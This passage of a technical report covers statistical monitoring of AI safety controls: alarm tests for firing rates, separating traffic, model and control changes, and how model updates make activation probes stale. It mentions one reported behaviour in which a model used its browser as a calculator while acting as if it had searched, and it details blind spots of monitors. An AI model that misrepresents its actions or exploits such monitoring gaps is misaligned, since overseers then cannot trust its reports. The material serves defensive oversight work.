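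These multipliers are the exponentials of the CUSUM's weights (the exponential of 0.693 is 2), but the two methods can still disagree. In the series above, the deployer's money after 405 requests would be 2⁸ × 0.9899³⁹⁷, or about 4.5, well short of 20. The CUSUM had already raised an alarm because it disregards earlier losses each time it returns to zero. This helps it react to a late change, but it also guarantees an eventual false alarm.

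The deployer doesn't have to guess the new rate in advance. Li multiplies the money by 1 + λ(x − p₀), where x is the latest observation and λ is the size of the bet. The test stays valid as long as λ depends only on earlier observations, so the bet can adapt as evidence accumulates.

The baseline is also an estimate, and Podkopaev and Ramdas account for its uncertainty. Their test was designed for a model's error rate, but it works for any bounded quantity, including a firing rate:

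1. Compute an upper confidence bound for the rate in the baseline window.
2. After each new observation or batch, compute a lower confidence bound for the rate since monitoring began, using a method that stays valid at all times simultaneously.
3. Raise an alarm if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus a tolerance.

If each bound has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The tolerance matters for large services because, with ten million independent requests in each period, a test can detect a rise from 1.00% to about 1.01%, which is too small to need action.

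The test tracks the average since monitoring began, so a late change takes time to show. After 100,000 requests at 1%, another 10,000 at 2% would raise the average only to 1.09%. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at each time step and raising an alarm when any of them rejects. This replaces the lifetime guarantee with an average time to a false alarm of at least 1/δ steps, where δ is the error level of each test. With one new test a day and δ = 0.002, that is at least 500 days.

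Clustering is still a problem for anytime-valid tests. The bet is fair only if each request has at most a 1% chance of setting off the control, given everything that came before it. In the earlier example, the chance rises to 10.9% once the same user has set off the control, so one busy user could make the money grow even if the overall rate hasn't changed. Podkopaev and Ramdas also assume independent observations. A deployer can get closer to independence by treating each user as one observation, whose value is the share of that user's requests that set off the control. The deployer would then be testing the average user's rate instead of the rate per request.

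### Choosing a baseline

All of these methods need a baseline window, a past period to compare against. The window's length matters because the baseline rate has a standard error too. If the baseline contains as many requests as the period under test, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is 41% larger than if the deployer knew the baseline rate exactly. If it contains four times as many, the standard error is only 12% larger. The deployer should also choose the window before looking at the rates, because using the month with the lowest rate as the baseline would make ordinary months look high.

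Usage follows daily and weekly cycles. Suppose a coding product has a firing rate of 1.0% on weekdays and 0.6% at weekends, with 10,000 requests every day. The weekly average is 0.89%, and a daily chart centred on it has a lower limit of 0.605%. About half of weekend days would fall below that limit, so the chart would raise a false alarm in about three weeks out of four.

Comparing Saturdays with Saturdays, or whole weeks with whole weeks, solves this. A more flexible solution comes from medicine, where some patients are more likely to die than others regardless of the surgeon. Gomon and colleagues describe a CUSUM that gives each patient a separate baseline probability, estimated from characteristics such as age and sex. A deployer could likewise estimate a baseline for each request from its hour, weekday and source product.

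When a deployer moves to a new model or opens its product to a new group of customers, it needs a new baseline, because the old one was measured on a different model or mix of customers. Xie makes a similar point about calibration, which may need to be suspended and rebuilt after such a change. Until the new baseline is ready, the deployer can detect only large changes. At 10,000 requests a day and with the clustering described above, collecting enough data for a baseline that could tell 1.0% from 1.2% would take more than 12 days.

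Even without a launch, a fixed baseline goes out of date. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, found that thresholds set once on early weeks fired on 12% of later uneventful weeks, compared with a nominal rate of 1%. The alternative is a lagged window, such as the previous four weeks, which moves forward with the data and so adjusts to slow changes in usage.

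A lagged window also hides slow changes that the deployer would want to know about. Suppose the rate grows by 2% every week, from 1.0% to 2.8% over a year. Each week's rate is only about 5% above the average of the previous four weeks. At the start, this is 0.05 percentage points, or less than one and a half standard errors for 70,000 independent requests, so no weekly comparison would stand out. Comparing each week with both a lagged window and a fixed one can catch both sudden and gradual changes. If only the fixed comparison raises an alarm, the change was probably gradual.

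### Watching many controls at once

Suppose a deployer tracks five categories of control on four products for five customer groups. This makes 100 charts. If each has a 0.27% chance of a false alarm per day, the deployer should expect about two false alarms a week.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of series. For 100 control charts, it widens the limits from 3 to about 4.2 standard errors. For 100 e-processes, it raises the alarm threshold from 20 to 2,000. Because the evidence grows exponentially after a real change, the higher threshold delays the alarm by much less than a factor of 100. With the bet described above and a true rate of 2%, the money reaches 20 after about 770 requests on average and 2,000 after about 1,940.

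The correction remains valid when the series are related, for example because one customer appears in several of them. A deployer could avoid the correction by pooling everything into one rate, though pooling can hide a change that affects only one group. It could also reserve the strict threshold for alarms that lead to disruptive action, and check the log when a series crosses the ordinary limits. But it has to count every series it examined, so scanning 100 charts and reporting only the one outside its limits still counts as 100 tests.

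### What an alarm establishes

An alarm is evidence that the rate has moved away from the baseline by more than chance would easily explain, but it is a poor guide to how far. If the true rate rises to 1.2% and the chart's upper limit is 1.30%, the chart can raise an alarm only on days when the observed rate is higher than the true rate. Estimating the size of the change fairly requires data from requests made after the alarm.

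An alarm also doesn't show that harmful requests or responses have become more common. Showing that would normally require labeling a sample of traffic by hand. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to do without labels. The method trains another model to predict when the deployed model will make large errors, then tracks the share of inputs whose predicted error exceeds a threshold, which is very similar to a firing rate. In a test on US census data, with separate models for each state, the method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false.

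The guarantee against false alarms depends on the assumption that inputs that exceed the threshold, but that the model handles well, don't become a larger share of traffic than they were in the calibration data. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this assumption in their experiments. For an AI control, the equivalent assumption is that false alarms don't become a larger share of requests. An influx of harmless security questions, as in the earlier example, would violate it. A sequential test would then correctly detect a rise in the firing rate, but it would be wrong to interpret this as a rise in misuse.

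A change can be too large to be noise and still have an unknown cause. Sepsis alerts across the 24 hospitals rose by about 19 standard errors, if each patient counts as independent. Chance can't plausibly explain a rise that large, but the counts alone couldn't show what caused it.

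## Separating a change in traffic from a change in the model or the control

A change in outputs that isn't due to chance could still come from the traffic, the model or the control. Watching live outputs more closely doesn't settle which of them changed. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) puts silent updates by a provider and changes in users' inputs in the same class of measurement failure, with the same warning signs, such as a change in the length of outputs. Separating the causes requires holding two of them constant while the third varies.

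### The two-by-two comparison

Suppose a control's firing rate rose from 2.0% in March to 3.5% in June, and the provider updated its system (the model and the control together) in between. The deployer kept samples of its requests from both months and can still use the March system, so it runs both samples through both systems.

| | March system | June system |
|---|---|---|
| March traffic | 2.0% | 2.3% |
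| June traffic | 3.0% | 3.5% |

The new system adds 0.3 percentage points on March traffic and 0.5 on June traffic. The figures differ because the update had more effect on the kind of request that became more common. Likewise, the change in traffic adds 1.0 points on the March system and 1.2 on the June system. Averaging the two figures for each cause gives 1.1 points for traffic and 0.4 for the system, which add up to the full rise of 1.5.

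The remaining 0.2-point difference is the interaction, the part of the rise that required both changes. Splitting it equally is only a convention. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, trace the method to the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa, who developed it in 1955 to compare rates between populations. She also gave a version that reports the interaction separately, which here would give 1.0 points for traffic, 0.3 for the system and 0.2 for the interaction.

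Often the provider has stopped serving the March system, so nobody outside the provider can run June prompts on it to get the 3.0%. The deployer has 2.0% and 3.5% in its logs and can get 2.3% by sending March prompts to the June system. These three figures allow only one split, with 0.3 points for the system and 1.2 for traffic. The traffic figure includes all of the interaction between the two changes, and the deployer can't find out how large that interaction was. The only remedy is to run June prompts on the March system while the provider still serves both versions.

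The interaction can be much larger than in this example. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 1,893 people wrote prompts to reproduce a target image. The researchers randomly assigned participants to OpenAI's DALL-E 2 or to one of two versions of its successor, DALL-E 3. They later ran prompts from the DALL-E 2 group and one DALL-E 3 group on both models and scored how closely the images matched the target.

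Compared with old prompts on the old model, old prompts on the new model scored 0.0084 higher, new prompts on the old model scored 0.0020 higher (statistically indistinguishable from zero), and new prompts on the new model scored 0.0164 higher. Jahani and colleagues credit the model with 51% of the total improvement because they change the model first. If they changed the prompts first, they would credit the model with 0.0144 of the 0.0164, or 88%. The average of the two orders is about 70%.

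Their experiment also shows that a change in the model can change the traffic. People assigned to DALL-E 3 wrote prompts 24% longer, and because the assignment was random, the model must have caused the difference. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) found a change in how 246 chatbot users worded their requests when they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, although those users chose when to move. A finding that traffic accounts for 1.1 points therefore doesn't mean that the rate would have risen by that much without the update.

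### Replaying a fixed prompt set

A fixed prompt set is a stored set of inputs that someone sends unchanged at intervals. To compare the control's firing rate on this set with its rate on live traffic, the deployer needs to build the set from a random sample of past requests, including their system prompts and earlier turns. Each request should start a new conversation, because a fallback can cause later requests in the same conversation to bypass the control.

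Using the same prompts also reduces the sample size needed. Distinguishing a firing rate of 2.0% from one of 2.3% takes about 36,700 independent requests in each period. If the deployer replays one set of prompts, and after the update the control starts firing on 0.4% of them and stops firing on 0.1%, about 4,400 prompts are enough, because prompts whose outcome stays the same add no noise.

Replaying only the prompts that set off the control before is misleading when the control reads responses. Suppose 1,000 prompts each have a 50% chance of setting off the control, depending on what the model writes. About 500 set it off in March. If the deployer replays only those 500 in June, about 250 set it off, and the rate appears to have halved even though nothing changed. A set full of flagged prompts can also trigger the additional checks that OpenAI applies to risky-looking accounts, which would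 change the result.

A stable total can hide changes in both directions. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, defines a drift statistic that counts these changes separately:

D = the share of stored requests whose outcome differs between two versions

If the control fires on 200 of 10,000 prompts before an update and 230 after it, D could be anywhere from 0.3%, if it fires on the same 200 prompts and 30 more, to 4.3%, if it fires on an entirely different set. Because models sample their answers, the deployer should also run the set twice on one version to measure D without an update. As *RADE* notes, D misses changes in an answer's content if the type of outcome stays the same.

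A replay can also differ from live use in ways that look like a model change. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tested this. OpenAI cut off real ChatGPT conversations after a user's message, had a newer model write the next reply, and used AI graders with fixed instructions to estimate the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Such a grader is much like a control that reads responses.

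They then compared the predictions for GPT-5.4 with its actual rates. To measure the error from the replay setup, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations on GPT-5.4 and compared the result with live use. To measure the effect of traffic, they had GPT-5.4 reply to conversations from GPT-5.2 and compared those replies with its replies to its own conversations.

Most of the largest errors came from the replay setup. The worst error was for a behaviour in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the live rate was 35.2. With a perfect setup, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

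A deployer can run the same check by replaying this week's requests this week. If the replay's rate differs from the live rate by more than chance would explain, the replay itself is causing the difference, and comparing its rate with March's would be premature.

Tools often cause such differences, because a web search today may return different pages from one in March. Replaying saved results avoids this, as long as the new model makes the same tool calls. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that the bank Nubank gives its customer-service agents synthetic responses to calls that would change something, which leaves the behaviour of the real systems untested.

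Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools, then asked a second model to pick the real run over the simulated one. The second model chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, close to chance, when the simulator had the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Without these aids, it chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time.

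Outsiders who have no stored traffic can use public conversations, though the estimates are less accurate. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat on each of three models. The predicted rates of misbehavior were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. In 63.9% of cases, the WildChat replays correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often. Replaying a public set can therefore show that the system now responds differently to those prompts, but it is a poor guide to how much the live rate changed.

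### Splitting the system's share into model and control

Rescoring is the most direct way to separate the model's effect from the control's. The owner runs the June control on stored March transcripts, which include both the prompts and the March model's responses. Since the text is identical, only the control can change the result. If the June control fires on 2.2% of the transcripts, it accounts for 0.2 of the 0.3 percentage points that the new system added on March traffic, and the model accounts for the other 0.1. For a probe, this works only if the owner saved the old activations or can still run the old model.

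Outsiders can rescore transcripts only if the provider offers the control as a separate service. OpenAI's optional moderation feature only comes close to this.

If the March model is still available under a dated name, the deployer can send it the March prompts in June. The traffic and model are then the same as before, so a change in firings suggests that the control changed. This test assumes that the dated model hasn't changed and that the provider applies its new controls to old models. Either assumption may be false. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), which monitored 189 endpoints hourly, concluded that undisclosed changes are widespread. Anthropic's stricter biology classifiers apply to Opus 5.5 but not to Opus 5, so a test on Opus 5 would miss them.

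A deployer can also run its own control, such as an open classifier that it downloads and keeps unchanged, on the March and June responses to the same prompts. If the classifier flags more of the June responses, the model, its hidden instructions or its routing has probably changed. If the classifier flags the same share but the provider's control fires more often, the change is more likely in the provider's control.

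This test fails when the provider withholds responses that the deployer's classifier would have flagged. Suppose the provider tightens its control in June and blocks many answers that it let through in March. The classifier never sees the blocked answers, so it flags fewer responses, and the model appears safer. Comparing only prompts that received full answers both times avoids this error, but it discards the most informative prompts. Direct tests of the model's text, such as the one in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), can use harmless prompts that no control blocks.

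Comparing controls that read only prompts with controls that read responses gives further evidence. If a text classifier that reads only prompts fires more often on fixed prompts, its owner has changed it. If the only increase is in firings after the model has begun to write, either the model or the response control could have changed. A stable prompt classifier does not rule out a change to the response control, because the provider can change one threshold and leave the other alone.

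| Comparison | What stays fixed | What it isolates | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompts on the old and new systems | Traffic | Model and control together | A deployer with old logs |
| New prompts on the old and new systems | Traffic | Model and control together | The owner, or a deployer while both systems are available |
| Old transcripts through the present control | Traffic and responses | Control | Usually only the owner |
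| Old prompts to the same dated model | Traffic and, if the name is reliable, model | Control | A deployer with old logs |
| Old and new responses through one's own classifier | Traffic and classifier | Model, hidden instructions and routing | A deployer or auditor with stored responses |

### Reweighting by user group

A regulator with monthly totals may be unable to send any prompts. If the totals are broken down by user group, the regulator can reweight them instead of running a replay. The figures below produce the same rise from 2.0% to 3.5%.

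| Group | March share of requests | March firing rate | June share of requests | June firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security firms | 10% | 11.0% | 20% | 13.1% |
| Everyone else | 90% | 1.0% | 80% | 1.1% |
| All | 100% | 2.0% | 100% | 3.5% |

Applying the June rates to the March shares gives 0.10 × 13.1 + 0.90 × 1.1, or 2.3%. Applying the March rates to the June shares gives 3.0%. These are the two replay results from the earlier table, obtained this time without sending a prompt. Kitagawa's formula averages the two orders in one step:

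traffic part = sum over groups of (average of the two rates) × (change in share)

system part = sum over groups of (average of the two shares) × (change in rate)

The traffic part is 12.05 × 0.10 − 1.05 × 0.10, or 1.1 points. The system part is 0.15 × 2.1 + 0.85 × 0.1, or 0.4 points. As Oaxaca and Sierminska note, the calculation requires only proportions and rates, so a provider could disclose these without revealing any individual's records.

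The method assumes that each group keeps sending the same kinds of requests. If security firms had switched from asking how attacks work to asking for working attack code, their rate could have risen from 11.0% to 13.1% without any change in the system, and the formula would still attribute the rise to the system. *The changing epidemiology of infection-associated mortality in Alzheimer's disease*, which applies the same formula to death counts, cautions that the split is arithmetic and does not identify a mechanism.

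Monitoring of medical AI has the same weakness. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, used a CUSUM adjusted for each patient's age and sex to monitor two commercial programs that read chest X-rays. They acknowledge that age and sex may not capture all the differences between patients. The vendors released no updates during the study, so the few drift signals must have had another cause, such as chance or a change in the X-rays. The researchers could not analyse these signals at one of the two sites because the platform deleted raw data after 30 days and they extracted that site's data too late.

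Finer groups make the assumption more plausible but the rates noisier. *Eleven-Year Trends in Stillbirth, Neonatal and Infant Mortality and Birthweight-Specific Risk*, a study of a maternity centre in Kazakhstan, found that mortality fell by 7.56 per 1,000 between 2015 and 2025. Lower mortality within birthweight groups contributed −8.01, and a less favourable mix of birthweights contributed +0.45. When the researchers pooled several years at each end of the period to reduce noise in the smallest groups, the contribution of the mix became −0.91. A deployer comparing one month with another could easily get the sign of a small component wrong in the same way.

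Group rates also guard against Simpson's paradox, in which the overall rate moves in the opposite direction from the rate in every group. For example, if security firms grew from 10% to 30% of requests while their rate fell from 11% to 10% and the rate for everyone else fell from 1.0% to 0.9%, the overall rate would rise from 2.0% to 3.6%.

### Estimating the mix from the flags

Label-shift estimation infers how common each kind of request is from the control's own flags. The Rogan-Gladen estimator does this for a single target. Lipton and colleagues extend it to several categories with a confusion matrix, which gives the probability of each flag for each true category. An analyst has to label a sample of old traffic by hand to estimate it. Suppose the sample gives these figures for a control that reads prompts:

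| True category | Flagged as cyber | Flagged as bio | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| Bio misuse | 10% | 70% | 20% |
| Harmless | 1.0% | 0.2% | 98.8% |

In March, 0.5% of requests are cyber misuse and 0.1% are bio misuse, so the control flags 1.40% of requests as cyber and 0.29% as bio. In June, the control flags 2.19% as cyber and 0.34% as bio. Each June flag rate is a sum of one column of the table, weighted by the unknown June shares of each type of request. The shares must also add up to 100%, so there are three equations for three unknowns, and solving them gives 1.5% cyber misuse and 0.1% bio misuse. Bio flags rose by 16% only because cyber misuse increased and the control labels some cyber requests as bio.

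Lipton and colleagues show that the estimate converges on the truth under three conditions. Every category in the new traffic must also appear in the old sample. The categories must produce different enough patterns of flags for the equations to have a unique solution. Requests within each category must look the same as before, which is the hardest condition to meet.

Suppose misuse stays at its March level, but a wave of harmless security questions raises the cyber false-alarm rate from 1.0% to 1.8%. Cyber flags rise to 2.20%. The method then wrongly estimates that cyber misuse has tripled and that bio misuse has fallen by two-thirds. If the false-alarm rate had reached 2.5%, the estimate for bio misuse would have been negative, which would at least have warned the analyst that something was wrong.

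Other versions use the control's scores instead of its flags. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes a soft confusion matrix, built from the predicted probabilities, and a maximum-likelihood method. The maximum-likelihood method treats those probabilities as if they were correct and estimates the shares that best explain them. All of these methods assume that the control hasn't changed, and for a control that reads responses, they also assume that the model hasn't. They are most useful after a replay has given the same result as before and it remains to find out what changed in the traffic.

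### Comparing customers

A provider's update usually reaches many customers, while each customer's traffic mostly changes for its own reasons. A rise at 40 of 50 unrelated customers in the same week therefore suggests that the system changed, while a rise at only one suggests that its traffic did. A deployer can compare its own products or clients, but comparing deployers requires data from the provider or an agreement to pool counts. The inference fails when an event changes everyone's traffic at once, such as news of a serious software vulnerability that users everywhere may ask about on the same day.

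Customers who remain on the old version make a better comparison. If the rate rises by 1.5 points among customers who upgraded and by 1.0 point among those who didn't, the difference of 0.5 points estimates the update's effect. This estimate matches the bottom row of the two-by-two table, with the old system's traffic coming from other customers.

The estimate assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the update. This would be wrong if security teams upgraded first because they were starting a new round of penetration tests. The estimated effect also includes changes in how people write prompts for the new model. Replaying old prompts excludes those changes, so the two methods can give different results even when both work properly.

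### Timing and records of the inputs

If providers make changes suddenly and users change slowly, a step in the rate for everyone at once suggests a change in the system, while a gradual slope in one group suggests a change in traffic. These conditions don't always hold. A provider that moves 10% of requests to a new model each day will produce a ten-day slope for everyone, and a customer that launches a new feature can produce a step even when the system hasn't changed. During a gradual rollout, comparing rates by the version string in the log is more informative than looking at the shape of the total rate.

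An ordinary-sized change in the week of a release could easily have happened without the release. Williams and colleagues found that the median variation in misbehaviour rates was larger within a single model's deployment than between successive deployments, although updates to the system prompt may explain some of the variation within deployments. The largest changes, however, tended to occur between deployments.

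Matching changes to dates also requires a record of what changed. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies and found that existing tools rarely connect monitoring signals to the model's history, so even a model's owner may have trouble matching the two.

Records of the inputs can help show whether a change in traffic explains a change in the outputs. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, suggests that hospitals could record the characteristics of their images when they accept an AI tool, then watch for changes in equipment, protocols and patients. *Monitoring Methodology for an AI Tool for Breast Cancer Screening* proposes that clinics check whether an anomaly in the tool's output coincides with a change in their patients' ages or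 ethnic origins.

A deployer could record the topics, languages and lengths of its prompts. If the firing rate jumps and none of these changes, a change in traffic becomes a less likely cause. But a rise from 2.0% to 2.3% is only three more requests per thousand, and a handful of new users could produce it without visibly changing any of these measures.

### Shapley values and causal graphs

When traffic, model and control can each be old or new, there are eight combinations to test and six orders in which to switch them from old to new. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among contributors, averages each factor's contribution over all six orders. The averages from the two-by-two table are the Shapley values for two factors.

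Researchers have mostly applied the rule to smaller pieces. Shanbhag, Ghosh and Rubin (2021), in *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift*, divide a change in a model's predictions among its input features or groups of data points. They replace parts of the new data with their old counterparts and rerun the model, so the observer needs both datasets and the ability to run the model on mixtures of them. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, compute how much each feature contributed to each prediction, then train a classifier to distinguish old contributions from new ones. Their method is for tabular data and does not cover a model that was itself updated. An observer who sees only flags has none of the inputs either method requires.

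Causal methods also require a graph of which factors influence which others. Mougan and colleagues cite earlier work that combines such a graph with Shapley values to find what drove a change. For an AI control, the analyst would have to decide whether the model influences traffic. In the DALL-E experiment it did, so the whole improvement of 0.0164 was an effect of the model, and 0.0084 of it didn't depend on people changing their prompts. Random assignment established this, and a log of live firings has no equivalent.

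### Patterns, likely causes and next checks

The table applies when the control is a text classifier. If the control is a probe, an update to the model can produce the patterns listed here for a change in the control.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The live rate rises, but fixed prompts fire as before | Traffic, or a system change that affects only new kinds of request | Compare user groups, then add recent prompts to the fixed set |
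| Fixed prompts fire more often before any output | The control that reads prompts | Look for changes in the provider's documentation and ask about thresholds |
| Fixed prompts fire more often, but only after output begins | The model or the control that reads responses | Score old and new responses with an unchanged classifier |
| An unchanged classifier also flags more of the new responses | The model, its hidden instructions or routing | Test the model's text directly |
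| An unchanged classifier flags the same share, but the provider's control fires more often | The provider's control | Ask the owner to rescore old transcripts |
| The live rate is steady, but different fixed prompts fire | Changes that cancel out | Sort the changed prompts by topic and by when the control fired |
| The rate steps up for all customers at once | The system, or news that affects all users | Replay the fixed prompts the same day |
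| The rate slopes up for all customers | A gradual rollout or a general change in use | Compare rates by version string |
| The rate rises in one customer group | Traffic in that group, or a rollout limited to it | Read a sample of the group's prompts and check its version strings |
| A replay of current traffic differs from the live rate | The replay setup | Compare system prompts, settings and tool results |

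## What a model update does to a probe's readings

When the control is a probe, replaying stored prompts can't distinguish a change in the model from a change in the probe, because a model update changes the activations the probe reads.

### Why a probe fits only one set of weights

The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, gives each prompt a score:

score = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations at one layer, usually a few thousand numbers, w is an equally long list of weights, and b is a constant. The dot product multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. Geometrically, x is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, w is a direction in that space, and the score depends on how far the point lies along that direction. Training finds a direction that separates labelled harmful prompts from harmless ones. The owner then freezes w, b and the threshold.

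Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to change its answers, which also changes its activations as a side effect. A frozen probe still measures the new activations along the direction it learned before the update. A probe that loses accuracy as a result is stale.

An update can move x without changing the score, if the movement is at right angles to w. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four open models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat version and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning the original on 800,000 samples. In these successors, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt had rotated by 17° to 35°.

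If the two kinds of prompt formed round clouds of equal size, a rotation by an angle θ would leave the old probe with cos θ of the available separation between them, or 87% for 30°. On the reasoning models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, which was more than cos θ in all four cases.

Tsatsos measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the main test, applying the old probes to a successor model changed their AUC by between −0.011 and +0.027. A large change in a model's internals therefore doesn't always make a probe stale.

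### How a shift in scores changes the firing rate

An update can change a probe's firing rate without changing its AUC, or the reverse, because AUC depends only on how the scores rank prompts, while the firing rate depends on how many scores exceed the threshold.

Suppose a probe's scores on harmless requests are normally distributed, and the owner sets the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so that 1% of harmless requests exceed it. Harmful requests make up one request in a thousand and score, on average, 2.5 standard deviations higher than harmless ones, with the same spread. The table shows what different updates would do.

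| Effect of the update | AUC | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.961 | 57% | 1.0% | 1.06% |
| All scores rise by 0.3 standard deviations | 0.961 | 68% | 2.1% | 2.20% |
| All scores fall by 0.3 standard deviations | 0.961 | 45% | 0.4% | 0.48% |
| Only harmful scores fall, by 1 standard deviation | 0.856 | 20% | 1.0% | 1.02% |

In the second row, the firing rate doubles although the probe ranks requests exactly as well as before. The probe catches more harmful requests but also raises more false alarms. In the last row, the probe misses four out of five harmful requests, yet the firing rate barely falls. A deployer would need about 1.2 million independent requests in each period to detect that fall reliably, according to the sample-size formula for comparing two periods.

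A small upward shift in the readings can multiply the false-alarm rate because the threshold lies in the tail of the distribution, and the proportional increase is larger for stricter thresholds. If the owner had set the threshold for 0.05% false alarms, the same rise of 0.3 would nearly triple the rate, to 0.14%.

Real probes show the same pattern. Tsatsos also tested the probes on harmless prompts that sound harmful. With the threshold unchanged, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of these prompts on the original models and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. On the wider test that included these prompts, AUC changed by at most 0.042 and rose in two of the four cases.

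Shire and Kim reached a similar conclusion about the updates they tested. Training a new probe on the updated model changed AUC by a median of no more than 0.01 in either direction, but the old threshold missed its false-alarm target. If the scores were normally distributed, a uniform shift of about 1.3 standard deviations would be enough to produce even their largest rise in false alarms, which was fifteenfold.

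### How often updates make probes stale

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* is the broadest test of staleness so far. It covers two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and probes for four targets: harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse. The probes read six layers, and the study trained five versions of each on different subsets of the data. It then froze the probes and applied up to twelve updates to each model.

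Five of the updates were forms of quantization. The other seven used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Three of these kept the added weights separate, three merged the same weights into the model, and the seventh used QLoRA, which quantizes the model before training the added weights. Each combination of model, target, update, layer and probe version is a cell. The full design had 2,880 cells, but only 2,520 were completed because some quantized versions of Gemma weren't publicly available.

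The study counted a fall in AUC of 0.05 or more as a large drop, and an AUC below 0.70 as a failure.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Large drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization to 8 or 4 bits | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights only | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, weights kept separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
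| LoRA, weights merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The gap probably exists because quantization, unlike fine-tuning, is designed to keep the model's outputs the same, which also tends to preserve its activations. The exact cutoff for a large drop makes little difference. With any cutoff from 0.03 to 0.07, the share of large drops stays below 7% for quantization as a whole and above 35% for each type of fine-tuning.

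The target mattered almost as much as the update:

| Target of the probe | Median AUC before the update | Large drops | Median change in share of targets caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | 57.1% | −6.7 points |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | 35.9% | −10.0 points |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | 21.0% | −11.7 points |
| Requests to refuse | 0.993 | 7.9% | −3.3 points |

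The last column shows that AUC alone can be falsely reassuring. The high-stakes probes had few large drops in AUC, but at a strict threshold they lost more of their targets than the other probes did. For an owner who runs a probe at a 1% false-alarm rate, that loss matters more than the AUC.

Fine-tuning a model on a subject doesn't necessarily damage the probe for that subject. Safety fine-tuning left the refusal probes fairly stable, while privacy fine-tuning did the most damage to the privacy probes.

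The evidence is narrower than a reader might expect from 2,520 cells. Many cells differ only in the layer or in the data subset used to train the probe, and merging the LoRA weights or keeping them separate made almost no difference to which cells had large drops. Both models are small compared with commercial ones, all the probes are linear, and the high-stakes prompts are synthetic. A provider's new release may also involve far more training than a LoRA update.

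Studies don't fully agree on how fragile probes are. The staleness study tested its refusal probes on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that share alarming words. Tsatsos used the same prompts and found almost no loss after much heavier fine-tuning. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, also used XSTest, and their ordinary probes lost 0.048 to 0.098 AUC after LoRA or QLoRA training on refusals. The choice of layer may explain part of the difference, because Tsatsos picked a layer that worked well for each model, while Bakker and Louizos averaged over six layers. A deployer can't assume that a result for one probe will hold for a provider's probe on another model.

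The staleness study measured how well probes separated labelled examples, in test sets with similar numbers of each kind where possible. It did not measure firing rates in live traffic, a further limit that matters most to someone outside the company. Neither of its main measures shows what happens at a frozen threshold, since AUC uses no threshold and the last column of the table holds false alarms at 1% rather than fixing the threshold. A 43% chance of a large drop in AUC is therefore weak evidence about the chance that a firing rate will change.

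### Repairing a stale probe

When an update makes a probe stale, the signal is usually still in the model. In the staleness study, new probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC across 42 cells. The updated models still separated the two kinds of prompt, but along a different direction.

Training a new probe requires labelled examples, but the study also tested a cheaper repair called realignment:

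1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and save both sets of activations.
2. Fit a map that turns each new set of activations into something close to the old one.
3. Apply this map to all later activations, then score them with the original probe.

The study tested realignment on 216 cells. It repaired all 111 that needed repair, and the other 105 didn't need it. Recovering half the lost AUC counted as a repair, which is a low threshold, but the results were much better than that. For privacy probes, AUC returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Maps fitted to randomly shuffled pairs made the probes worse, so the gain came from matching each prompt's old and new activations.

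*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports a similar repair for models still in training. Probe performance fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps, and a map fitted without labels restored it in all nine cases. Rotating the activations back recovered only about half of the lost performance, so the update had also stretched or shifted them.

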